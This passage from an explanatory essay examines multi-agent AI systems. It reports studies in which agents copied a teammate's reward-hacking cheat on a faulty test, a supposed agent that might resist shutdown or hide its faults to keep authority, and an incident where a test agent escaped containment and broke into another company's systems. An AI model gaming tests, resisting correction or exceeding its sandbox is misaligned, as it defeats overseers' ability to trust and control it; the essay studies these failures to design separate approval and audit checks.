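Centralised groups beat flat ones only in financial analysis, and only narrowly. Whether agents could check or discuss one another's work mattered more than whether one agent was in charge, and the task mattered even more. Financial research divides naturally into parts, but each step in the game depends on the last. One team gave an agent the job of checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

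In the study's best-known figures, Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These are estimates, based on transcripts, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. By the simpler measure of how many tasks failed, the groups' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the larger figures alongside its theorem, but they don't measure how many errors a coordinator catches.

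*From Spark to Fire* (2026) found a drawback of coordinators. Errors quickly saturated groups that communicated through a hub, but built up more slowly in decentralised ones. The paper treats an error like an infection, which grows at first if βρ(A) > δ, where β is the rate at which agents pick up an error from their neighbours, δ is the rate at which they shed it, and ρ(A) reflects how the group is connected.

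The two results are compatible, because a hub can stop the errors it recognises and still pass the ones it misses to the other agents. Both results concern how errors spread. They do not establish who is responsible for the errors, because a coordinator can check work without having to answer for it.

### Copying an accepted cheat

Agents can pick up rule-breaking as well as mistakes from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to write code to get round a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

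Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The effect varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. That is far below 94%, but still about five times the rate for agents working alone. A rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass. Removing it from the record might work better, though Vaid did not test this.

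Warnings from honest agents worked best if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it had already been accepted there. The location of the warning also mattered, as a note in the record above an honest agent's code made almost no difference in another experiment. If the same holds for other tasks, the second agent in Maya's shop would need to raise its concern before the coordinator approves the deletion, and in a place where others will act on it.

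The agents seem to have cheated because they saw signs that cheating would succeed and examples of how to do it, rather than because responsibility was diffused across a large group. With an empty record, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. By contrast, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Vaid did not assign or measure responsibility for the result, so the study can't show whether naming a responsible agent would have helped.

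### An agent with nothing to lose

A more basic objection is that holding an AI agent accountable makes no sense. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that accountability influences people partly before they act. A human administrator about to delete 4,000 records knows they could lose their job over a mistake, so they may check again. The second agent has no job to lose. Maya can switch it off and its developers can retrain it, but these are repairs to software and give it no personal stake in the decision beforehand.

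One reply is that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either, and that holding the company responsible is enough. DeBardeleben largely agrees, but adds that the company's liability has to lead to controls on the agent before it acts. Otherwise, liability matters only in the inquiry afterwards. Another reply is that developers could build agents that care about their own survival or reputation. DeBardeleben answers that such an agent might resist being switched off, or hide its faults to keep its authority.

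One of Vaid's results complicates the objection. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised the agent behind it, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The record mentioned both the reversal and the penalty, so either could have caused the drop. Signs of enforcement may therefore influence agents that have no career to protect, but most agents still cheated, so the effect is too weak to rely on.

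DeBardeleben also warns against blaming the agent. In July 2026, an agent in an internal OpenAI test escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, taking about 17,600 actions over several days. No person directed each step, but OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced hacking techniques, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. Calling the agent "rogue" suggests that the remedy is a better-behaved model and draws attention away from the people who set those conditions.

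DeBardeleben recommends that whatever proposes an action should not be the only thing that approves and audits it. In Maya's shop, the second agent could list the records to delete, a separate program could block the deletion of any with a guarantee still in force, and Maya could approve the rest. Another process could then compare what the agent deleted with what she approved. Using copies of one model for all the automated steps would weaken these checks, because the copies could share a blind spot, as Doug and Mira did.
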